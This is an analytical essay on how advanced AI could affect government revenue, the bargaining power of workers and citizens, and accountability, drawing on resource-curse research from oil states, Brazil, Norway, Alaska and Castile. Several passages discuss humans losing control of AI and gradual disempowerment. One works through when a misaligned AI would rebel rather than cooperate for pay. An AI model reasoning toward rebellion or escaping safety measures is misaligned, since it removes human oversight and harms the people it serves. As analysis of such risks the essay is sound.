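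If rapid growth and loss of control happen at the same time, governments may need money before they can collect it. Payroll tax revenue could fall in the first year, while profits might go untaxed until the third or fourth. Legislatures are also slow to respond to economic change. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the American debate about Chinese imports came only after the damage to workers was entrenched. They suggest that Congress could pass laws in advance that take effect automatically. For example, a law could require the government to start buying shares for the public once capital's share of income passes a set level. They also warn that if the owners of capital receive most of the gains, waiting for proof could make some reforms impossible, because the owners would have more power to block them.

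If humans are going to lose control of AI before it brings abundance, governments will have to fund any safeguards that could prevent this from today's taxes. A regulator with an annual budget of $10 billion would cost the United States about 0.03% of GDP, so the government could afford one long before an AI boom. But compensating companies and workers for a long pause in AI development could cost far more, and a government with little revenue to spare might hesitate to order a pause.

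Government revenue could rise enormously even after people lose control of AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, tax revenue booms in 2028, after people's last plausible chance to stay in charge. But revenue gives a government fiscal capacity only if officials can choose how to spend it. Suppose a government collects €100 billion, and ministers can choose how to spend €60 billion of it. Revenue then triples to €300 billion, but AI systems that nobody can replace commit €270 billion to power stations, data centres and their own maintenance. Ministers control only the remaining €30 billion, so their fiscal capacity has halved.

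If humans lost control of the AI systems running the treasury, those systems might still pay everyone a generous basic income, but people would have no way to make them continue. This would be true even if parliament still voted on the budget every year and the accounts were in perfect order.

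## What happens to the bargaining power of workers, citizens and states

If whoever paid people a basic income stopped paying, people could get it back only if they still had something the payer needed. Economists measure this kind of bargaining power by asking what each side would have if talks failed, which they call its fallback. A simple rule is that two sides who gain from cooperating split the gain equally:

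each side gets = its own fallback + ½ × (value of a deal − both fallbacks)

Suppose a warehouse earns 100 a day when its staff work and nothing when they strike. The staff have no other income, and the two sides split the gain from a deal evenly, so each gets 50. Then the owner installs AI and robots that can do most of the work, and the warehouse earns 90 a day even during a strike. A strike now costs the owner only 10 a day, so the staff get 5. If they could earn 20 a day elsewhere, they would leave, because the owner would pay at most 10 to keep them.

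The equal split is an assumption, and the side that can wait longer often gets more than half. People who became rich before their work lost its value could hold out for months. But even if the owner gave in completely, the staff would get only the 10 that their strike costs the owner.

Automation can also increase some people's leverage for a while. If only five electricians can keep a data centre running, their strike costs the owner all of the centre's daily earnings until a robot can do the job.

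### Taxpayers, soldiers and voters

Citizens have similar leverage over governments, which lose tax revenue when people strike or emigrate. In the earlier budget example, wage taxes still make up half of revenue after the boom, so this leverage would shrink but not disappear.

Governments also need soldiers and police officers to obey. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at demonstrators, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Armed drones would follow such orders unless somebody had designed them to refuse. AI could also make protests rarer. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes research finding that Chinese local governments have responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which have helped to suppress it.

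A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but AI could make voters cheaper to persuade. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support and can pay to change people's opinions. When persuasion gets cheaper, a single elite divides the public faster, because in a divided public it can win a majority for a new policy by persuading only a few people. If two elites compete, the public may become either more or less divided. Competition between parties may therefore protect voters better than the vote alone.

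### Governments and AI companies

A government has a lot of leverage over AI companies on its own territory because it can cut off their data centres' electricity, change the law or seize the companies. Carvalho argues that the companies could gain leverage too. As tax revenue from wages fell, the government would have to make a deal with the AI sector to raise money from it, and the sector would gain influence over how the money was spent. Companies could also deny a foreign country access to AI, which would be like a strike by much of that country's workforce. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case, in which AI stays expensive and a few companies face little competition.

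The power of such a threat depends on the alternatives. Suppose AI adds 30 to a country's output and only one foreign company supplies it. By the rule above, the company can charge 15. If free, downloadable AI could do the work 80% as well, the country could get 24 without the company. A deal would then add only 6, and the company could charge only 3. Downloadable models are some months behind the best ones, so they are already a useful fallback for many purposes. But Carvalho warns that advanced AI may still need a lot of computing power to run, and that governments might restrict free models for security reasons.

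Countries without AI industries would need something else to bargain with. Carvalho thinks developing countries may have little except critical resources such as rare minerals. But controlling a single bottleneck can give a country considerable power. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues call this dependence a critical vulnerability for the West. The dependence also gives other countries a reason to build their own chip factories. A country that controls a bottleneck might do well to trade its leverage for something lasting, such as shares in AI companies, before its customers find a substitute.

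### Why elites shared the vote

Rich elites in the nineteenth century gave poor people the vote, even though they could expect the poor to vote for higher taxes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites feared revolution, and that promising money would not have been enough to prevent one.

In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, for example when a recession has brought crowds onto the streets. The rich can respond by sharing money or power. If they only share money, they will stop once the streets are quiet, and the poor know this. If they extend the vote, the poor majority sets taxes from then on.

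Suppose the highest practical tax would bring the poor 10 a year, and people value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's. A revolution would be worth 120 to the poor after subtracting what the fighting would destroy.

| What the poor get | Worth to them |
|---|---|
| A revolution | 120 |
| Money whenever they are a threat, which is 1 year in 10 | 29 |
| Money whenever they are a threat, which is 8 years in 10 | 162 |
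| Money this year, if they will never be a threat again | 10 |
| The vote, forever | 200 |
| The vote, with a 5% chance each year of losing it for good | 103 |

If the poor are rarely a threat, money alone is worth only 29, so the rich have to share power. If the poor are a threat in eight years out of ten, the rich can keep power by paying them in those years. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before full democracy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism survives its crises, notes that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party.

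British history fits the theory fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, proposed electoral reform in 1831 after years of riots, saying he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Further attempts at reform failed in the 1850s, when Parliament saw little danger. A recession followed, and in July 1866 riots broke out in Hyde Park. The next year Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War explains some of that.

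Fear of revolution was not the only reason countries extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class probably contributed, especially to votes for women. In later work with Naidu and Restrepo, they found that democracy does not always reduce inequality.

AI could put workers in the position described in the table's fourth row. If they are about to permanently lose the power to strike, a promise of support is worth little more than the first payment. They would do better to demand something hard to take back, such as constitutional rights or shares in their own names, while they can still strike effectively. *Position* (2026) makes a similar argument for a "token tax", a charge on the small units of data that AI systems process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to look after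 citizens.

The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away, but France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the following year. In the table, a 5% yearly risk of losing the vote halves its value, which is still ten times that of the single payment. In a later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that very unequal societies are less likely to keep democracy, because democracy costs the rich more there and so gives them more reason to overthrow it.

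British workers kept the vote after 1867 partly because factories and armies still needed them. Their history shows that rights can last after unrest ends, but it is much weaker evidence that rights would last if people were no longer needed as workers or soldiers.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations will stop investing in people once AI can do people's work. They think states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. Technology companies give engineers free meals because the engineers could leave. States pay for schools because educated people produce more and pay more tax.

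Companies would first hire fewer junior staff, then use AI for more and more senior jobs. A common objection is that some work will always need a person, since most parents want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine reply that demand for teachers won't help if nobody has a reason to fund the school. A state that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might also fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. They compare this with the "resource curse", in which governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals neglect their people. They suggest treating a large rise in the share of government revenue that comes from companies as a warning sign. That share averaged 11.5% across rich countries in 2022.

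In one of their historical examples, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. AI could concentrate power and wealth again if a few people could run an army with it.

Drago and Laine don't consider any of this inevitable. They want developers to build AI that helps people do their jobs and serves individual users, and they want stronger democratic institutions.

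Their argument is less convincing about voters. Governments already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it. In the United States, programmes for the elderly grew from about 8% of federal spending in 1950 to 44% in 1996, although most recipients had stopped working. Retired people have time for politics and largely want the same things from the government, while workers lobby for many different industries. The Political Quarterly describes how "grey power" restricts governments in ageing democracies, where older voters want low inflation to protect their pensions, even if that slows growth. If AI put most adults out of work, they would be a much larger group than today's retired people, with an equally clear shared interest.

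Young workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, but the owners of AI companies would not expect to need a basic income. Pensions also come from economies that still run on human work. Still, laws and habits may protect people more than this comparison suggests. Judges, officials and soldiers who believe in elections will usually respect the result even if the voters are not economically useful, at least while people still hold those jobs.

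Slow neglect may also matter less than faster dangers. A coup, a propaganda campaign or a misaligned AI could end democracy within months, whereas a government that stopped funding schools would take years to weaken its people. The dangers are connected, though, because workers who have been replaced by machines can't strike to resist a coup. In March 1920 a general strike helped defeat a coup in Berlin within days, but it would have achieved little if machines had been running the railways and power stations.

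### Whether owning capital is enough

People who owned enough of an AI economy could live without wages, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that their ownership would not keep them in charge. Millidge compares them with the landed aristocrats, who owned most of the important capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats had little or no power.

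The new wealth came from factories, mines and railways instead of farmland. Much of it went to newcomers who started with one factory and reinvested the profits, and no landowner could buy a share in all of them. Landowners also knew too little about industry to charge the highest rent factory owners could have paid. Millidge thinks independent AI systems could build up their own capital in the same way, by keeping a little of what they earned. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen the gap. People could therefore lose practical control long before they lost most of their shares.

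Suppose the wealth of today's owners grows by 50% each time the economy doubles, and newcomers get the rest. After five doublings, the economy is 32 times larger and those owners are 7.6 times richer, but their share of it has fallen from 100% to 24%. They would enjoy abundance while losing most of their influence, which is roughly what Millidge expects.

The best reply, from a reader of the essay, is that human owners would probably keep most of the capital if developers could make AI reliably loyal without making it less competitive. The owners would be like aristocrats whose industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them and whose managers hid nothing from them. Other readers point out that the law gives AI systems no property rights, and that many heirs of the European nobility are still rich. But the nobility's property depended on the governments that protected it, and revolutions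 and land reforms ruined many noble families.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that if everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone's savings would grow at the same rate, and today's shares of wealth would last forever. In that case, the poorer half of American households would still own only a few per cent of the country's wealth, and people with no savings would still have none, even if the economy grew a thousandfold.

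Hendrycks and colleagues want to give people economic leverage like the power workers now have to withhold their labor. Ordinary shares might not provide it, because the machines keep running when a shareholder sells. One possibility is to let each citizen decide whether a small part of the country's computing power runs. Millions of people acting together could then stop much of the economy, as they can now with a general strike, unless someone had built enough computers outside the scheme to make up for the loss.

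### What people could offer AI systems

People may also have to bargain with AI systems themselves. People can withhold electricity, repairs and new chips as long as AI depends on humans for them. They could also offer AI systems something in return for cooperation. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI systems legal rights, such as owning themselves and making contracts, as an alternative to relying on safety measures that stop them from escaping.

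An AI whose goals conflict with its owners' has little to lose by rebelling if it gets nothing from obedience. Suppose a successful rebellion would be worth 100 to the AI, a failed one would be worth nothing, and the chance of success is 20%. Rebelling is then worth 20 on average, so the AI would do better to cooperate if it could earn and keep 30 by working under contract. If its chance of success rose to 60%, the same offer would no longer be enough. The AI would also have to trust people to keep their promise, and people would have to trust the AI to keep its own once it became stronger.

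Property rights would also make Millidge's worry more serious, because AI systems that had them could save, invest and eventually own most of the economy legally. An agreement that made a sudden takeover less likely could therefore speed up gradual disempowerment.

### Leverage under the three orders

If abundance comes first, people have savings, but their leverage also depends on how they became rich. They can still strike effectively if AI made them more productive at work, but if it replaced them, they still have votes and their strikes cost employers very little.

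Comfort might also stop people from demanding lasting rights. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, partly because both governments feared a communist revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the resulting equality reduced unrest and helped delay democracy for decades. Generous payments from AI profits could have the same effect. South Koreans won free presidential elections in 1987 after mass protests, but their economy still depended on their work.

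If humans lose control first, most people will still have jobs and pay taxes at the point of no return. Armies will still need soldiers, and AI systems will still need people for physical work. Workers could shut down the power stations, but this would hurt them as well, and few would see a reason to do it while life seemed normal. A strike for higher pay would not help, because an employer could raise pay and still be unable to take decisions back from AI.

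If abundance arrives at the same time as humans lose control of AI, people lose their leverage just as there is more to bargain over. Parliament passed the 1867 reform 13 months after the Hyde Park riots, and Britain still needed its workers just as much by then. Suppose instead that the cost of the warehouse strike to the owner fell steadily from 100 to 10 over two years. The staff could get 50 at first but only 5 at the end, so they would lose nearly 2 with every month of negotiation, and the owner would gain by prolonging the talks.

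## Whether resource wealth makes governments less accountable

Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, meaning that they rely mainly on windfall income and need little tax from their citizens. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" borrows from research on these states, so the argument depends partly on how good that research is and how closely AI income would resemble oil income.

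### How oil money could weaken democracy

According to the theory, a government that sells oil to foreigners can tax its citizens lightly or not at all, which gives them less reason to demand a say in how it spends its money. Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings wanted to tax them.

The government can also spend resource revenue on subsidies, public-sector jobs and favours, which give people fewer complaints and more to lose by opposing it. It can bring business associations and other independent groups under its control before they become an opposition. If people protest anyway, it can afford more police and soldiers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collects examples from earlier research. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped keep one party in power, and the Republic of Congo used a boom in the 1990s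 to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

Oil could also hold back democracy without the government doing anything. In most countries that grow rich, people move into factories and offices, where they learn specialised skills and gain bargaining power over elites. Oil production employs few people, so a country can get rich from it without most of its workers learning such skills.

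The historical evidence supports some parts of this theory better than others. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew after foreign aid and remittances from Jordanians abroad fell in the 1980s, as the theory predicts. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle East to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy.

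### Comparing oil countries with other countries

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a yearly score that runs from 0 for a complete dictatorship to 10 for a full democracy. The statistical model was roughly:

democracy score = constant + a × oil exports as a percentage of GDP + other influences

The other influences included mineral exports, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the country's score five years earlier. With these held constant, each additional percentage point of GDP from oil exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower five years later. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45% of GDP, this corresponds to a score about 1.5 points lower than with no oil exports.

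Oil also makes a country richer, and in the model richer countries are more democratic, which offsets some of the damage. Ross calculates that discovering oil worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income had been $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

It is less clear how oil has this effect. When Ross controlled for the share of revenue that governments raised from ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Controlling for government consumption reduced it by 7%, and controlling for military spending by 6%. Either these are poor measures of what the theory describes, or oil has most of its effect in some other way. Higher taxes also seemed to make countries more democratic, but the effect faded within two or three years.

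A bigger problem is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to use fixed effects, which means comparing each country only with itself at other times. This removes the influence of anything that doesn't change, such as a country's colonial history. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. But many countries' dependence on oil changed too little in 26 years for the method to detect much, so the result doesn't prove that oil is harmless.

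Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore assembled much longer records, some going back to 1800, and used fixed effects throughout. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries one at a time. According to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), Haber and Menaldo found signs that resources had harmed democracy in only eight of these countries. In 19, democracy and resource wealth had risen and fallen together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

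Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data. One of their two objections was that studying oil countries alone can't show how oil affected them. If a patient takes a pill and their temperature falls from 40°C to 39°C, the pill seems to work, but not if the temperatures of similar patients who didn't take it fell to 37°C. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy.

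They also objected that most of the two centuries are irrelevant. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1960s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table shows Andersen and Ross's figures for how often countries became democracies before and after 1980.

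| Yearly oil income per person | Chance of becoming a democracy each year, 1940–1980 | The same, 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether a dictatorship became a democracy. At the later transition rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, compared with about 27% for one with more than $100 of oil per person.

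The difference remains when Andersen and Ross use fixed effects and control for the spread of democracy among neighbouring countries, but its size depends heavily on when they assume the change happened. If it happened in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it happened in 1984, it lowers the score by 4.7 points. Even with the 1984 date, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy over time within oil-producing countries.

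Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, because the records of who nationalised what, and when, are too unreliable. The timing also fits other explanations. Oil prices, for example, had risen enormously by 1980, which would have enriched governments even if they had kept the same share of the profits.

Latin America doesn't fit the general pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. One possible reason follows from Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that rich elites resist democracy because they fear higher taxes. If oil pays for schools and clinics, poor voters have less need to tax the rich, and the rich have less to fear from elections. This would matter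 most in very unequal countries, including much of Latin America.

In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) says there is robust evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive and increases some kinds of corruption. Ross is not independent, having been one of the main participants in the dispute. But this claim is better supported than the 2001 claim, and narrower, since it concerns dictatorships that already exist. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil had no average effect on countries that were already democracies.

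### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Comparisons between countries can mislead because of unmeasured differences. Towns in the same country are easier to compare, and Brazil's funding rules make the comparison unusually fair. The federal government gives each municipality an amount of money that depends on its population bracket, so a town just above a threshold should get noticeably more than a town just below it, although the two are otherwise much alike.

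Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used these jumps to estimate what extra money does to local politics. They measured corruption with the results of audits that the federal government had carried out in randomly chosen towns. When transfers rose by 10%:

- the share of towns with serious violations rose by 7.3 percentage points, from an average of about 45%;
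- the share of the mayor's opponents who had a college degree fell by 2.7 percentage points;
- the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 percentage points.

So mayors became more corrupt and also more likely to keep their jobs. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft:

public services = mayor's competence × (budget − money stolen)

If voters expect 90 units of revenue to reach public services and the mayor steals 9 more than they expect, services fall a tenth short of expectations and the mayor looks incompetent. If voters expect 180, the same theft leaves services only a twentieth short, so the mayor loses less support and has more reason to steal. Easier theft then attracts worse candidates, and these weaker opponents make the mayor even safer.

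Two further predictions of the model came true. In towns just above the thresholds, voters punished mayors less for corruption that the audits exposed, and extra money increased corruption more where the mayor's opponents were less educated. Towns with more money might break more rules simply because they sign more contracts, but that explanation doesn't predict either result.

The money also did some good. Brollo and colleagues cite a study of the same transfers in the 1980s, in which towns that received more money spent more on schools and more of their people learned to read. They also cite research on Brazilian towns that found oil, where spending rose but the quality of services hardly improved.

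In this model, any increase in the budget makes theft easier, wherever the money comes from. The Brazilian results therefore don't show that a government would behave better if it raised the same amount through taxes. That depends on whether taxpayers watch tax money more closely than other revenue.

### Whether taxpayers watch more closely

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) reports an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia, run as part of a public awareness campaign. It compared people's reactions to a government that received a windfall and one that taxed them, and also varied what they learned about the government's spending. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, people were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes.

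This is direct evidence for the step in the rentier theory that Waterbury doubted. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of its eight claims. That checks the calculations, but it would take a new experiment to show whether people in other countries react the same way, and whether they are still paying attention a year later. The tax effect faded quickly in Ross's data from 1971 to 1997, which suggests that they might not be.

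### Whether AI income would have the same effect

Most AI profits now go to private companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, oil did democracy no measurable harm under this arrangement. After a boom like the one in the earlier budget example, governments would also still rely heavily on taxing work, so they would not be rentier states. Private AI companies could use their wealth to influence the government, but the studies of oil states weren't designed to measure that danger.

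Plans to share AI wealth could change this. A public fund like the one Sanders proposes would give the government a large income that few of its citizens had worked for, much as nationalisation did for the oil states. High taxes on AI profits could do the same. They would count as ordinary taxes in Ross's model, but a handful of companies would pay them, and most people would have no more reason to monitor how the government spent the money than if it came from oil. A policy meant to support people who had lost their wages could therefore make the government less accountable to them.

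Paler's experiment suggests a partial remedy. Suppose the government has €10,000 of AI income per person. It could keep €4,000 for public services and pay everyone €6,000, or it could pay everyone €10,000 and then tax €4,000 back. The sums are identical, but people might watch more closely how the government spends the €4,000 if it had first been in their own bank accounts. This effect might not last if they came to think of the tax as a formality.

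AI could also make governments easier to monitor. In *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), Paler distinguishes citizens who lack the will to restrain politicians from those who lack the information. Brollo and colleagues cite evidence that Brazilian mayors were less likely to win re-election after an audit exposed them as corrupt. Brazil could audit only a sample of its towns, but an AI might be able to check every invoice in every town. Better information would help only if voters still cared enough to act on it and could trust the AI that did the checking.

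AI income may weaken accountability more than oil income does, because AI could bring in the money by replacing workers. Oil income doesn't make nurses, teachers or mechanics less useful, so even a rentier state usually needs many of its people. When Ross added exports of food and other farm products to the model, they had no antidemocratic effect. This could be because farming employs far more people than oil for the same value of exports, or because it produces less easy money for the government. The test can't separate the two explanations. If jobs protect democracy, evidence from oil states understates the danger from AI.

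Oil states also need foreign buyers. When the price of oil collapses or other countries impose sanctions, the government may have to ask its own people for money, and they can ask for something in return. People would have fewer chances to bargain like this in an economy where AI and robots produced most of what the government needed. Such an economy is still not close, because AI companies need paying customers and most countries have to import their chips.

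How much an AI windfall would harm a country probably depends on how democratic it already is. The oil studies are fairly reassuring about rich democracies. Ross notes that large oil discoveries seem to have done no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. But those countries went on taxing their workers, and oil never became most of what they produced. No rich democracy has had a windfall large enough to replace its people's wages. The evidence is more worrying for dictatorships. Oil seems to have helped many of them survive, and AI could give them both money and better surveillance.

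The most important difference between oil and AI may be that oil can't do work. The Shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil income on the armed forces. But in late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike and cut off most of its exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. Iran didn't become a democracy, so the revolution shows only that a ruler with oil money still needs oil workers and soldiers. If AI replaced both, the ruler would depend on the AI instead, and if it was misaligned, the government could end up answering to the AI rather than to its citizens.

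## Whether it mattered which came first, good institutions or the windfall

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, decades before an oil company found the country's first giant field in 1969. Nigeria was still a British colony when drillers struck oil there in 1956. Norway now owns the world's largest national investment fund, while Nigeria has had decades of military rule and lost billions of dollars of oil money to theft. If Norway did better because its institutions came first, that is a good reason to build institutions for AI before the money arrives. Resource booms are the closest thing in history to a test of this idea.

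### What 87 countries showed

By the 1990s economists knew that countries exporting a lot of natural resources tended to grow slowly. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) asked whether this depended on how well a country was run. They compared average growth in income per person across 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resource wealth by exports of raw materials and farm products as a share of national income in 1970. Each country had an institutional score from 0 to 1, which averaged ratings of the rule of law, the civil service, corruption, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts.

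Their main result, with other influences on growth held constant, was:

change in yearly growth = (−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional score) × change in resource share

The table applies this to a country whose resource exports are higher by 10% of national income.

| Country with this score | Institutional score | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 percentage points |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | −0.57 |
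| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 |

A country with Nigeria's score would be about a fifth poorer after 25 years than it would have been without the extra exports. The harm disappears at a score of 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries had institutions that good, and all of them were rich.

Mehlum and colleagues explain the pattern by how ambitious people spend their time. They can run businesses or try to get the oil money through lobbying, bribery or theft. Chasing the oil money pays no better than running a business if officials are honest, but if they aren't, a bigger windfall draws people away from running businesses. The remaining firms lose customers, and the country can lose more than the extra oil is worth.

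In their model, the quality of institutions is what a business owner gets from the windfall, divided by what a "grabber" gets. It is 0 if grabbers take everything and 1 if grabbing brings no advantage. To avoid the curse, a country needs at least this much:

lowest safe quality = windfall ÷ (windfall + possible profits from ordinary business)

Suppose ordinary business could earn profits of 75. A windfall of 25 then requires institutional quality of 0.25, and one of 225 requires 0.75. A country with institutional quality of 0.5 gets richer as its windfall grows to 75, but any further increase makes it poorer.

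So institutions that coped well with a modest windfall might fail with an enormous one. None of the 15 countries with the best scores had resource exports above 18% of national income in 1970. In the earlier budget example, the AI boom gives the owners of capital extra income equal to about a quarter of GDP. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest the reassuring cases involved fairly small windfalls. But the model depends on a shortage of people who can run businesses, which AI might end.

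The study is weaker than it looks as a test of which came first, because its institutional ratings date from the 1980s, after most of the growth they are supposed to explain. A country that had grown quickly could have paid for better courts by then. Mehlum and colleagues cite another study that tried to avoid this problem by predicting institutions from latitude and the share of people who speak a European language. It found the same pattern, but some results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used death rates among early European settlers instead.

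The most famous successes also contribute little to the result. Norway produced no oil in 1970, so its figure covers only older exports such as fish and timber. Diamonds later made up 40% of Botswana's GDP, but its resource exports in 1970 were only 5% of its income.

The 0.93 threshold is not firm either. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to steal or tax than crops, their figures imply that the harm disappears at a score of about 0.60. Chile and Malaysia scored above that.

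### Three ways of saving oil money

When Norway found oil, it already had a government that could stand up to oil companies, and it imposed heavy taxes and strict controls on them, according to Fortune's *How sparsely populated Norway amassed $1.8 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (2025). The savings fund came later. In 1974, the finance ministry sent parliament a report on how to use the money. A committee proposed a fund in 1983, and parliament passed the law in 1990, according to NBIM's *The history*. The government made its first payment into the fund in 1996, 27 years after the discovery.

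In 2001 Norway limited what the government could take from its oil fund to about 4% a year, the real return it expected on the investments. The limit is now 3%. The fund was worth 21,300 billion kroner at the end of 2025, or 3.8 million kroner for each resident, according to Norskpetroleum's *Management of revenues*. If the forecast return is right, the government can take 3% of that each year, about 114,000 kroner per resident, without shrinking the fund. But a majority in parliament could abandon the limit at any time.

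Alaska acted sooner, though it missed its first chance to save. In 1969 oil companies paid the state $900 million for drilling rights, several times its annual budget, and within a few years the state had spent most of it. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, voters changed the constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its capital. Since 1982 the state has used some of the earnings to pay every resident a yearly dividend.

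The dividend gave people a personal reason to defend the fund. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to use part of its earnings to balance the budget. But Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, which left it short of money whenever oil revenue fell. After oil prices collapsed, the governor halved the 2016 dividend to $1,022. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide the amount annually, whatever the formula in the law said. Since 2018 the earnings have paid for much of the state government as well as the dividend, and Alaskans argue almost every year about how to divide them.

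The capital, which the constitution protects, has survived these disputes better than the dividend, which rests on an ordinary law. Designers of a public fund for AI wealth could learn from this, because a promised dividend may not last if the government has given up its other taxes and needs the same money.

Nigeria became independent in 1960. Soldiers seized power in 1966, and a civil war followed from 1967 to 1970, partly over the region with the oil. When oil prices rose sharply in 1973, a military government received the money. From 2000 to 2003, oil and gas supplied an average of 77% of government revenue, compared with 24% in Norway, according to IMF figures in Drelichman and Voth (2008), *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*.

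In 2004 an elected government in Nigeria also set up an account to save the extra revenue from high oil prices. The account held about $20 billion at the start of 2009 and less than $4 billion by the middle of 2010. Oil prices had fallen, and the account was partly meant to cover such shortfalls. But the governors of Nigeria's states also disputed the account's legality and pressed for their shares of the money. The federal government had opened an account as Norway had, but it couldn't get the governors to leave the money there.

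Norway and Nigeria differed in more than their institutions. Nigeria had more than ten times as many people as Norway, so it had far less oil per person to save. Its borders also joined regions that had little in common except British rule.

### Silver and the Cortes of Castile

Norway's experience suggests that a well-run country is safe from the resource curse, but Spain was also fairly well run when American silver arrived. In a companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum and colleagues discuss the possibility that resources make institutions worse, giving badly run countries a "double resource curse". Drelichman and Voth argue that silver made institutions worse in Castile, the kingdom that made up most of Spain.

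In Castile's assembly, the Cortes, representatives of 18 cities voted on new taxes. A king who wanted more tax revenue would normally have had to offer the cities more influence in return. But mine owners in America paid a fifth of their silver directly to the Crown, which the king could collect without the Cortes's approval. Silver's share of royal revenue peaked at only 29%, in 1587–89, but silver was important because bankers would lend far more to a king who had a regular supply of it. By 1598 the Crown's long-term debt was seven times its annual revenue, while Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his annual revenue.

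According to Drelichman and Voth, this let the king spend first and ask the Cortes for money afterwards. In 1575 Philip II stopped repaying the short-term loans he had used to fight a revolt in the Netherlands, and asked the Cortes to triple the main sales tax. While they argued, unpaid Spanish troops sacked the loyal city of Antwerp. The Cortes then doubled the tax and got little in return.

After the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588, the cities attached conditions to a new tax and set up a commission to enforce them. From the 1620s the king filled the commission with his own supporters. After 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

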